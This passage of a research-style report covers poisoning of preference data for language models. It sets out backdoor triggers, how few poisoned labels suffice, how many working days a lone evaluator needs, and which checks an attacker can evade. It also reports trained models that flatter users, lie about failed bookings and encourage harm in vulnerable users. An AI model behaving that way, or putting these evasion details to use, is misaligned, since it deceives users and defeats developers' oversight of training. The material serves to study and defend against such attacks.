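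OpenAI's pre-release checks failed in a way that also matters for deliberate attacks. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the Times investigation, which reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns and that the company overruled them when A/B testing showed users kept coming back.

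A test based on user ratings is unlikely to catch a fault that user ratings helped to cause. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and will hold back a model over its behaviour even when A/B results look good. An attack that changed a model's answers on one narrow subject would be even harder to catch in an A/B test, because few of the users would raise that subject.

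### How much users reward flattery

The data on whether people prefer flattery are more mixed than the episode might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study for Meta, examined three public datasets. It used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched human judgements on about 92% of test items. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

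| Dataset | Who judged the answers | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference for agreement is harmless, since the gap is often largest where the user is right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, whose voters most resemble ordinary chatbot users. Its voters clearly favoured answers that endorsed mistaken moral claims, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured answers that didn't. The task may explain part of the difference, because Chatbot Arena voters pick the answer they personally like.

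Even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. When two answers in Chatbot Arena differed in how agreeable they were, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. If nothing else distinguished the answers, a Bradley-Terry model would give the agreeable one a reward lead of ln(0.59/0.41), or 0.36. With β at 0.1, optimal training would multiply its odds over the other answer by about 37. For Community Alignment, the same calculation gives a factor of only 2.7. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites formal work from the same year showing how optimising a learned reward can amplify biases in the preference data.

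But ratings are not the only source of flattery, and may not be the main one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after every major training stage of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On all three of their benchmarks, the models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. These models were trained on published datasets rather than ongoing ratings from their own users, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's account. Still, a developer who finds that a model is sycophantic shouldn't assume that the evaluators caused it.

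### Models that learn whom to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that even if only a few users reward bad answers, the majority's ratings can fail to protect everyone when the model can tell users apart.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with safety training, and trained it in a loop. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, the simulated users rated its answers, and the researchers used KTO to train the model on those ratings. The updated model then started the next round. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics.

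At first, all the simulated users rewarded answers that served them badly. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in people who said they were tempted. It also learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, because they couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when the model admitted one. The model learned all this without being shown examples. Its answers varied at random, and training reinforced those that earned better ratings.

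Williams and colleagues then made the therapy simulation more realistic by having only some users, the vulnerable ones, reward harmful encouragement. Each conversation came with a description that made vulnerable users seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot and other users seem independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others properly. The model also learned to do this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so it needed only some recognisable difference between the groups.

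The other 98% offered so little protection because signs of a vulnerable user work like a trigger phrase. The majority's ratings all come from conversations without those signs, so they have little influence on what the model learns to do when the signs appear. If the model had no information about the user, it would have to give everyone the same answer, and the majority's ratings would determine that answer. The model usually has no such information about paid evaluators, but users reveal a great deal about themselves in ordinary chats.

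The vulnerable users' ratings were honest by the definition used earlier, because they liked the answers. But Williams and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately train harmful behaviour in the same way, for instance by using a chatbot's memory feature so that the behaviour appears only with their own profile. An attacker who pretended to be a certain kind of person might be able to aim the behaviour at real people who fit the description. Williams and colleagues did not test either version.

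The researchers' attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations in which the model behaved harmfully worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings but taught it to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the model that targeted 2% of users, because it scored no differently from the original model.

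Some companies now run a loop like this in their products. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes turning users' interactions with the company's coding model into rewards and producing a new version about every five hours. A short cycle would let an attacker see quickly whether their feedback was having an effect. It would also let the developer replace a damaged version quickly, if someone noticed the damage.

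Williams and colleagues used only simulated users in their experiments, and a language model decided what vulnerable users would like. They call their setup for risky choices unrealistic because the simulated users who took the harmful option always had a good experience. The same behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model. It is unknown whether 2% of real users would rate answers this way consistently enough for a model to learn from them.

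## Whether more honest data dilutes the attack

The simplest way to combine evaluators is to put all their labels into one dataset and train on it. A developer who counts on this for protection is counting on dilution, which rests on an argument like this:

- One person can submit only so many labels.
- As honest people add labels, that person's share of the data shrinks.
- Every honest label works against the false ones.
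- A large enough dataset therefore makes the attack harmless.

Adding honest data doesn't by itself dilute the attack, because an honest label counteracts a false one only if it concerns the same kind of prompt and the same behaviour, and most honest labels don't. The attacker's share of the labels does shrink as honest ones are added, since one person can realistically produce only so many unless they control several accounts.

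In the earlier example, where honest evaluators prefer answer *a* 70% of the time, an attacker who always clicks *b* needs about 29% of the labels on the subject to reverse the majority. If there are h honest labels on the subject, the attacker needs just over 0.4h false ones. A larger dataset raises that number only if it includes more honest labels on the same subject.

| Attacker's target | False labels needed against 100,000 honest pairs | False labels needed against 1,000,000 honest pairs |
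|---|---|---|
| A preference that every pair bears on | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| A subject that always makes up 1% of the pairs | 400 | 4,000 |
| A subject that makes up 1% of the first 100,000 pairs and none of the rest | 400 | 400 |
| Prompts with a private trigger | No majority to reverse | No majority to reverse |

Dilution works in the top two rows, where the attacker needs a fixed share of the data, but not in the third, where the extra honest labels are all on other subjects. The saboteur among 100 evaluators in the earlier example had the same advantage, supplying 1% of all the labels but 60% of those on one subject.

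An attacker with a private trigger still has to supply enough labels for the model to learn from. In the toy reward model with a trigger, honest pairs don't change the trigger's weight. If the developer goes through the data once in batches of 32, each poisoned pair moves that weight once, by the learning rate times the pair's gradient divided by 32. Two hundred poisoned pairs therefore move it the same distance whether there are 10,000 honest pairs or a million.

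More honest data can dilute the attack if the developer uses only a sample of the data. A random sample of 10,000 pairs from a million would contain about two of the 200 poisoned ones. Real language models also use the same parameters for many subjects, so unrelated data may have some effect, but only experiments can show how much.

### A near-constant number of documents

The largest experiments on this question concern pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest models on half and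 double that amount. With three repeats of every combination, they trained 72 models in total.

The attack made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document opened with some ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues added 100, 250 or 500 of these documents and measured perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

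With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a 20-fold fall in the poisoning rate made no real difference.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse the rest, and varied the amount of harmless instruction data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

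They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German after a trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. On 1,000 examples, raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20, as one would expect if each example shifts the model by an amount that depends on the learning rate.

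"Near-constant" doesn't mean exactly constant. For the German attack, the formula that best fitted the results was

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k),

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. Under this formula, a dataset 100 times as large (100,000 examples instead of 1,000) requires only about 17% more poisoned examples for 80% success. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so it is risky to extend this one far beyond 100,000 examples.

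The fine-tuning experiments show that unrelated data dilutes the attack very little, but they do not test what happens when honest examples of the attacked behaviour become more common. In the Llama experiments, the number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples. All the extra clean data was harmless instructions, which have little to do with whether the model should comply with a harmful request.

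In another experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models with 90 or 180 examples out of 10,000, then trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these counterexamples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%, although thousands of unrelated examples in the original training had not prevented the attack. The counterexamples also had an advantage because the models were trained on them last.

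Even data unrelated to an attack can weaken it if it comes after the poisoned data. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, enough harmless data afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero. In a pretraining experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, continued training on clean text also weakened the backdoor, but slowly. A developer who keeps updating a model on new feedback might therefore unknowingly weaken an old attack, as long as the attacker has stopped. An attacker whose labels are mixed evenly through the data doesn't face this problem.

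### Whether the finding applies to preference pairs

The attack should also resist dilution in preference data, because there too honest evaluators don't label prompts containing the attacker's private trigger. The numbers 250 and 90 probably don't apply, because Souly and colleagues' attacker writes the exact text that the model learns to produce, whereas an evaluator usually just marks one of two answers as better.

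*PoisonBench* gives a sense of how much this matters. It tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on two attacks, both with a trigger and mostly with DPO:

- **Content injection** makes a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the preferred answers to include the name in 3% of Anthropic's 160,800 pairs, or about 4,800.
- **Alignment deterioration** makes answers less helpful, truthful or honest, or worse at following instructions. The attacker swapped the labels on 5% of the 61,966 pairs from UltraFeedback, or 3,098, choosing pairs whose answers were similar in overall quality but differed in the targeted respect.

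Content injection was much less effective with preference pairs than with supervised fine-tuning data. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in how often poisoned models mentioned the target after the trigger compared with clean models, averaged over the four targets.

| Model | Poisoned preference pairs | Poisoned fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 3.6 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5 | 95.3 |
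| Qwen1.5 14B | 81.9 | 96.7 |

Larger models were safer in some families but not in others. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14B model and 54 for the 32B model. In the Yi-1.5 family, it fell from 2.3 to 0.7 points as the models grew, and Llama 2 13B was far more resistant than Llama 2 7B. The second attack lowered helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points but honesty scores by at most 12. So the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs depends heavily on the model and the goal, even if it doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

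The attacker's goal mattered as much in Hillel and colleagues' attack through user ratings. Poisoning 200 of 2,000 ratings led to insecure code in 60% of free answers, while poisoning 5,000 of 10,000 in a preliminary experiment led to invented facts in only 16%.

The choice of trigger in *PoisonBench* mattered just as much. With the same number of poisoned pairs, Llama 3 8B mentioned Tesla 97 points more often after "SUDO" and 94 points more often after "energy saving mode", but only 7 points more often after "please" and 6 points more often after "What do you think?". People often write "please" to a chatbot, and the honest labels on those prompts give the model no reason to prefer answers about Tesla, so they may have diluted the attack. However, *PoisonBench* did not count how often each phrase appeared in the clean data. It attributes the difference to how out of place the phrase looks,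 and a smiley was as weak a trigger as "please".

Honest labels on prompts that merely resemble the trigger may offer little protection. In another *PoisonBench* experiment, every prompt ended by stating the current year. The clean pairs, 97% of the data, used 2022 or 2023, and the poisoned 3% used 2024 or 2025. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score stayed at about 63 for the clean years and fell to about 27 for the poisoned ones. It was also about 28 for 2026, which did not appear in the preference data. The clean pairs helped the model learn which years were not triggers, rather than teaching it to ignore the year.

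### Share or number

*PoisonBench* also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of how often the target appears rises in a straight line with the rate. For Tesla and Llama 3 8B, the fitted relation is

log f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the frequency and r is the poisoning rate, both as fractions. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2.

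This line suggests that small doses of poison have little effect, although *PoisonBench* concludes that even minimal poisoning can substantially change a model's behaviour. If the logarithm is natural, which roughly matches the measured results, the line predicts that Llama mentions Tesla in 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.07% with 0.1% of the pairs poisoned, 0.25% with 1% and 4.5% with 3%. Small doses have little effect because they multiply an already low frequency by a small factor. The relation also can't hold everywhere, since the same model's formula for Trump gives a frequency of almost 190% at a poisoning rate of 3%.

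These results cannot show whether the attack depends on the share of poisoned pairs or their number. The dataset always had 160,800 pairs, so each extra percentage point also added about 1,600 poisoned pairs. Separating the two effects requires keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed while changing the amount of clean data, as Souly and colleagues did. Training for longer on the same mixture doesn't separate them either, because each pass repeats the poisoned pairs along with the honest ones. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 8% of the pairs for a small model that handles images and text, and the attack remained effective through five passes.

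Hillel and colleagues, who did vary the two amounts separately, conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned ratings. They suggest that this is because poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback is "largely orthogonal": it pushes in unrelated directions and so cancels very little of the attack's effect.

The strongest evidence that the poisoned share of the data matters comes from untargeted damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction ε of the text used to pretrain language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of ε. This is the case in the first row of the dilution table, where all the honest data dilutes the poison.

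They also analysed a simplified model, a linear regression in which each example carries information about only one feature. A cap τ limits how far any example can move the result. Leaving out constants and the error that the cap itself causes, the damage takes one of two forms:

- If each feature has only a few clean examples, the damage is about ετ².
- If each feature has many clean examples, the damage is about (ετ)².

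Suppose more honest data cuts the poisoning rate to a tenth of what it was. If every feature has plenty of clean examples, the average damage falls to a hundredth. If clean examples are scarce, it falls only to a tenth, because the poison hits fewer features but does as much damage as before to each one it hits. Those features have too few clean examples to outweigh even one poisoned example. The lower average therefore matters little to an attacker who has chosen a particular subject.

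Halder and colleagues do not study preference data, and their exact results apply only to the simplified model. But the comparison explains most of the apparent conflict. The attack depends on the attacker's share of the labels that bear on the target. If new honest data covers the target as often as the old data did, the attacker's share of the whole dataset is an equally good measure. If the dataset grows by adding new topics, or if the attacker has a private trigger, the number of poisoned labels is a better guide.

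It is less clear whether the share or the number of poisoned pairs matters more in policy optimisation. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the poisoning rate mattered more than the number of triggered prompts in PPO, but they did not hold the number of poisoned pairs fixed while enlarging the dataset. The share could plausibly matter at this stage. If honest prompts enlarge the pool but the developer trains on a set number of prompts from it, fewer of those will contain the trigger, and the model will have fewer chances to write a harmful answer and get a high score for it.

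### The attack in working days

How much work one evaluator must do depends on whether the attack needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of pairs. In the experiments on Anthropic's harmlessness data, poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, or 212, was enough to corrupt a reward model, but the backdoor generally reached the language model only at 5%, or about 2,130 pairs.

If a pair takes three minutes, including the time to write a prompt and read both answers, an evaluator working seven hours a day completes 140 pairs a day. The three-minute figure is assumed, not measured. The ranges in brackets are for one to five minutes per pair.

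| Dataset and hypothesis | Matching 0.5% in the experiment | Matching 5% in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| About 42,500 pairs, as in the experiment | 212 pairs: 1.5 days (0.5–2.5) | 2,130 pairs: 15 days (5–25) |
| A million pairs, if the number matters | 212 pairs: 1.5 days (0.5–2.5) | 2,130 pairs: 15 days (5–25) |
| A million pairs, if the share matters | 5,000 pairs: 36 days (12–60) | 50,000 pairs: 357 days (119–595) |

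If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, one person could poison a million-pair dataset in three working weeks. If the number needed grows slowly with the dataset, as in Souly and colleagues' formula for the German attack, that would add about a day. If success depends on the share of pairs that are poisoned, the same attack would take one person well over a year of full-time work, or 17 people about a month.

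The shorter estimate seems more likely for DPO with a private trigger, because honest pairs don't contain the trigger and the model trains directly on the poisoned ones. Either estimate could be right for PPO. An attacker who wants to change how the model answers everyone faces the longer estimate or worse, because 5% of the labels may not be enough without a trigger.

All these figures assume that the evaluator can spend every working hour on poisoned pairs. An evaluator who poisoned only a tenth of their labels to avoid suspicion would need about 150 working days to produce 2,130 poisoned pairs, even if the size of the dataset made no difference.

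## Detecting bad labels and bad evaluators

A developer can look for poisoned feedback by checking evaluators or individual labels. The developer checks an evaluator by examining many of their answers together, and can then retrain them, dismiss them or discard everything they submitted. A label can be checked against a prediction based on the rest of the data, then removed or reversed without knowing who gave it. Most of these checks work best on careless evaluators, who make mistakes throughout their work. An attacker can avoid suspicion by answering mostly correctly and placing false labels where a check is weakest.

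### Testing people

The most direct test is the gold question, an item whose right answer is already known. Suppose a developer hides 20 gold questions among each evaluator's tasks and flags anyone who gets fewer than 15 right. If honest evaluators get each one right 90% of the time, the results are as follows.

| Evaluator | Right on each gold question | Chance of being flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 1.1% |
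| Clicks at random | 50% | 98% |
| Reverses every choice | 10% | almost 100% |
| Reverses a random tenth of their choices | 82% | 14% |
| Reverses choices only on a subject the gold questions don't cover | 90% | 1.1% |

Twenty gold questions are enough to catch evaluators who click at random, but an attacker with a narrow target is no more likely to be caught than an honest evaluator. Gold questions also need a correct choice that no reasonable person would dispute, so one of the two answers has to be clearly better. An evaluator who picks the longer answer only when both look equally good would get all of these questions right and still bias the model towards length.

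Ordinary users won't take a test, but a developer can hide one in normal use. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes having two models answer the same prompt when the developer already knows which model is stronger. A user who usually picks the stronger model's answer is probably paying attention, so the developer can give that user's ratings more weight. The weaker model will sometimes write the better answer, so each comparison is only weak evidence about the user. If honest users pick the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, the developer needs about 60 comparisons per user to tell them from random clickers with a 5% error rate in each direction, and many users will never rate that many answers.

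When several people judge the same items, a developer can also measure how often they agree. If two evaluators pick the better answer with probabilities p and q, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on a share of pairs equal to

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Two honest evaluators who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs. A random clicker agrees with anyone on 50%. A saboteur who judges equally well but always picks the answer they think is worse agrees with an honest evaluator on 32%. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of each kind of error, it needs about 80 shared pairs to tell the random clicker from the honest evaluator.

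No single agreement threshold works for every project, because normal agreement varies. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of pairs, while human annotators in *TaP* (2025) agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs. Language models in *TaP* agreed with human annotators on up to 90% of the sample, so a model could serve as a cheap second judge, but an evaluator who secretly copied a chatbot would then get an excellent agreement score.

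Response times can help identify careless labels without a second evaluator. Two 200-word answers take about a minute and a half to read at 250 words a minute, so an evaluator who clicks after ten seconds probably hasn't read both in full. Cox reports that contractors who review other OpenAI contractors' work treat very fast completion as one sign of AI use. But timing can miss a saboteur who deliberately picks the worse answer, because they have to read both and take as long as anyone else. It can also miss a lazy evaluator who waits before clicking.

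### Estimating error rates without known answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their example was the patient record, in which many entries contain errors of measurement. The method starts with a guess at the right answers and alternates between two steps:

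1. Estimate how accurate each evaluator is, given which answers are probably right.
2. Estimate which answers are probably right, given how accurate each evaluator is.

The full model gives each evaluator a separate error rate for each possible correct answer, such as the chance of clicking *b* when *a* is better. The example below uses one accuracy per evaluator and assumes that *a* and *b* are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. Four people judge six pairs, and the starting guess for the probability that *a* is better in each pair is its share of the votes.

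| Pair | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dan | Chance *a* is better: start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *a* | *a* | *b* | 75% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 2 | *b* | *b* | *b* | *a* | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 3 | *a* | *a* | *b* | *b* | 50% | 74% | 95% |
| 4 | *b* | *b* | *b* | *b* | 0% | 8% | 3% |
| 5 | *a* | *a* | *a* | *b* | 75% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 6 | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | 50% | 26% | 5% |

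In round 1, each person's accuracy is the average probability that the answers they chose are better. Ana's accuracy is (75 + 75 + 50 + 100 + 75 + 50) / 6 = 71%, the same as Ben's and Chloe's. Dan's is (25 + 25 + 50 + 100 + 25 + 50) / 6 = 46%.

Each accuracy p is converted to odds, p / (1 − p), which are 2.43 for Ana, Ben and Chloe and 0.85 for Dan. The odds that *a* is better are the product of the odds of everyone who chose *a*, divided by the product of the odds of everyone who chose *b*. On pair 3, Ben's and Chloe's votes cancel, which leaves 2.43 / 0.85 = 2.9, or a 74% chance that *a* is better. A plain vote count would leave this pair tied.

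In round 2, the updated probabilities give accuracies of 87% for Ana, 79% for Ben and Chloe, and 27% for Dan. The odds on pair 3 rise to about 19 to 1, or 95%. Because Dan's accuracy is now well below 50%, his vote counts as evidence for the *other* answer, so a saboteur who reverses every choice helps the developer. This also makes pair 4, the only unanimous one, slightly less certain than pair 1.

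Six pairs are far too few to accuse anyone. The votes could also mean that Dan is honest and the other three are saboteurs. If every accuracy and every right answer were reversed, the model would assign exactly the same probability to these labels. The method's result agrees with the majority only because it starts from the vote shares.

A developer may want to know which evaluators contribute nothing, and accuracy alone is a poor guide to that. Raykar and Yu (2011), in *Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, defined spammers as people who label at random, for example without looking at the item, and designed a score that is close to 0 for them and close to 1 for good annotators. With two possible labels, the score is

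(α + β − 1)²,

where α is the chance of choosing *a* when *a* is better and β is the chance of choosing *b* when *b* is better. A random clicker has α = β = ½ and scores 0. Someone who always clicks *a* has α = 1 and β = 0 and also scores 0. Dan scores 0.22, because his labels carry information once the developer reverses them. The score is also roughly what a label is worth. At a score of 0.25, a developer needs about four labels to learn as much as from one perfect label.

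Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the full Dawid-Skene method to preference data. They allowed three labels (*a*, *b* or a tie) and scored each evaluator by their average chance of giving the right label, so random clicking would score about a third. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs judged by 227 people, the average score was 0.65 and most people scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues found that some people scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled very few pairs. A developer who dismissed the lowest scorers would therefore mostly have removed people who had labelled too few pairs to be judged reliably.

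*RE-PO* (2025) also estimated a reliability for each of the 227 people. It found that most were reliable and gave less weight to the labels of a sizeable minority. Its estimates may reflect the same shortage of data.

Huang and colleagues used the scores to choose the training labels and to give more weight to pairs on which reliable evaluators agreed. With DPO, the method raised Llama 3 8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's from 78.2% to 77.1%. They planted no attackers, so the results don't show how many the method would catch or how many honest people it would wrongly flag.

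The scores seem to unfairly penalise people who judge ambiguous pairs, although the paper says they don't. In the example above, a person who saw only tied pairs would get an accuracy of 50% in round 1 however carefully they judged.

### When each pair has only one label

Dawid-Skene cannot estimate an evaluator's accuracy when every pair has a single label, as in Anthropic's data, because the estimate never moves from its starting value. Suppose the estimate of Ana's accuracy starts at 70%. With no other votes, the method gives each answer she chose a 70% chance of being better. Her new accuracy is the average of these chances, which is again 70%. A starting estimate of 40% or 95% would also stay the same.

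Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013, is designed for comparisons and can get round this in some cases. It adds an honesty parameter η for each evaluator to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(evaluator picks *a* over *b*) = η × σ(r(*a*) − r(*b*)) + (1 − η) × σ(r(*b*) − r(*a*)).

An η of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, 0.5 means random clicking and 0 means reversing every choice. If the scores predict that honest people prefer *a* 73% of the time, an evaluator with η = 0.1 should pick it 32% of the time. The method estimates the scores and the η values together. Labels from someone with η = 0.5 don't affect the scores, because the two terms add up to 50% whatever the scores are.

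Crowd-BT was designed to rank a fixed list, where each item appears in many comparisons. Two evaluators can then contradict each other without judging the same pair, for example if one puts *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* and the other puts *z* above *x*. But in chatbot data, most answers appear in only one pair. A developer can still use the formula by letting a reward model supply the scores, because training it on one answer also affects its scores for similar answers. An attacker can avoid even this indirect comparison with other evaluators by writing prompts about something nobody else discusses.

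A single reliability figure also gives cover to an attacker who is honest most of the time. Suppose a skilled evaluator picks the better answer 90% of the time on ordinary pairs and reverses their choices on the 5% of pairs about their target. Their overall accuracy is

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10% = 86%.

If the attacker's honest colleagues are right 70% of the time, Dawid-Skene would give the attacker's vote more weight than anyone else's. The attacker's vote would carry odds of 6.1, while two honest votes against it would multiply to 5.4. One attacker would therefore overrule two honest people on the target subject, although the two would win a simple majority vote. Estimating reliability separately for each subject would help if the developer knew which subjects to separate and had enough labels on each.

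### Judging one label at a time

The simplest check on a label is the reward model's loss. A label that contradicts a confident prediction has a high loss, so a developer can train a reward model, sort the pairs by loss and remove the top few per cent. This works if the reward model hasn't learned the false preference.

That condition fails when the attacker uses a trigger. In the earlier toy model, honest evaluators choose the safer answer 80% of the time, and the attacker chooses the more harmful one 80% of the time on triggered prompts. Once the reward model has learned both patterns, the attacker's typical label has a loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.22, the same as a typical honest label. The labels with high loss, −ln 0.2 = 1.61, come mainly from honest evaluators who disagreed with the majority. Removing the pairs with the highest loss would therefore remove mainly honest labels and leave most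 of the poisoned ones in place.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested loss filtering on a Mistral model with 5% of the pairs poisoned. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison, whether the poisoned pairs were chosen at random or for their effect. Removing pairs with the *lowest* loss caught 60% of the poison selected by DPO score, but did little against the other kinds. That still left poison amounting to about 2% of the original data, and selected pairs had created a strong backdoor at only 1%. Checks on the model's internal representations and gradients also failed to separate out the poison.

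A developer could check each evaluator's labels against a reward model trained only on everyone else's. If nobody else used the trigger, this model would treat it as a meaningless word. The clean 7B reward model in the SUDO experiments agreed with 73% of honest labels on triggered prompts, so it would agree with only 27% of the labels from a person who reversed every one. Agreement that low should stand out after a few dozen labels if the developer looks at the triggered prompts separately. An attacker with two accounts could defeat the check by using the same trigger in both, because each account's labels would help train the model that checks the other's.

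Flips without a trigger can also escape a loss filter if, like RankPoison's, they fall only on pairs with a small score gap.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic data in different random orders. For each pair of answers, they averaged the models' score gaps between the chosen and rejected answers. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average gap was negative, meaning the models scored the rejected answer higher overall, even though they had been trained on those labels.

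GPT-4 judged the validation pairs as a check on whether these labels were wrong. It agreed with only 16.4% of the human labels in the 500 pairs with the lowest average gap, 54.4% where the gap was near zero, and 95.6% in the 500 pairs with the highest. Reversing the labels on the fifth of the training data with the lowest average gap improved reward models trained on those pairs. The models disagreed most on pairs with the lowest and highest average gaps, so the average gap is a better sign of a bad label than disagreement between models.

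However, GPT-4 may share the majority's tastes, and some of the rejected labels may be honest minority views. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) likewise found that a reward model trained only on the pairs it classed as robust led to better RLHF results than one trained on all of Anthropic's data. Neither result shows that the filter would catch an attacker. Ten models trained on the same data would all learn the same backdoor, so a vote among them would not expose it. Randomising the training order averages out chance differences between the models but leaves the false labels in the data.

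Influence functions measure a label's effect. They estimate how the loss on a set of trusted pairs would change if training gave one particular pair slightly more weight:

influence of pair *i* = −g(trusted)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(*i*).

Here g is the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss changes as the model's parameters change, and H measures how sharply the total training loss curves. A positive value means the pair makes the reward model worse on the trusted pairs.

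With a single weight for length that starts at zero, a trusted pair in which the preferred answer is one unit shorter has a gradient of 0.5. A training label that favours an answer one unit longer has a gradient of −0.5, so its influence is 0.25/H. A label that favours an answer five units longer has an influence of 1.25/H. The flipped labels that most help an attacker who wants longer answers are therefore also the easiest to find this way. But an honest evaluator's label favouring the longer answer in the same pair would get the same score.

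In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the method on two sets of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in one set to favour longer answers, and 4.17% in the other to favour more sycophantic ones. The table shows what share of the clean labels each method would wrongly flag to catch 80% of the flipped ones, compared with 80% for random flagging.

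| Method | Clean labels flagged, length | Clean labels flagged, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 34% | 51% |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 64% | 70% |
| Reward model's uncertainty about the pair | 67% | 72% |
| Nearest neighbours among trusted pairs | 70% | 77% |
| Statistical distance from trusted pairs | 72% | 76% |

The second row is equivalent to loss filtering, because ranking pairs from lowest to highest confidence in their labels gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest loss. Influence functions did much better, and also beat GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers prompted to pick the more helpful answer. Both models date from 2024, so a current one might do better.

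The method is practical for large datasets. Min and colleagues compressed each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which took 11 hours for 100,000 pairs. Calculating all the influence values then took about a minute and a half.

Choosing the trusted pairs is harder. Min and colleagues needed as few as 50 to find the length bias, but when they took the pairs from a different dataset, the detector performed little better than the simpler methods. They used pairs in which the better answer was also the shorter one, so a developer needs to know what kind of bias to look for. For a secret trigger, the trusted pairs would probably have to contain the trigger, and a developer who knew it could find the poisoned prompts with a text search.

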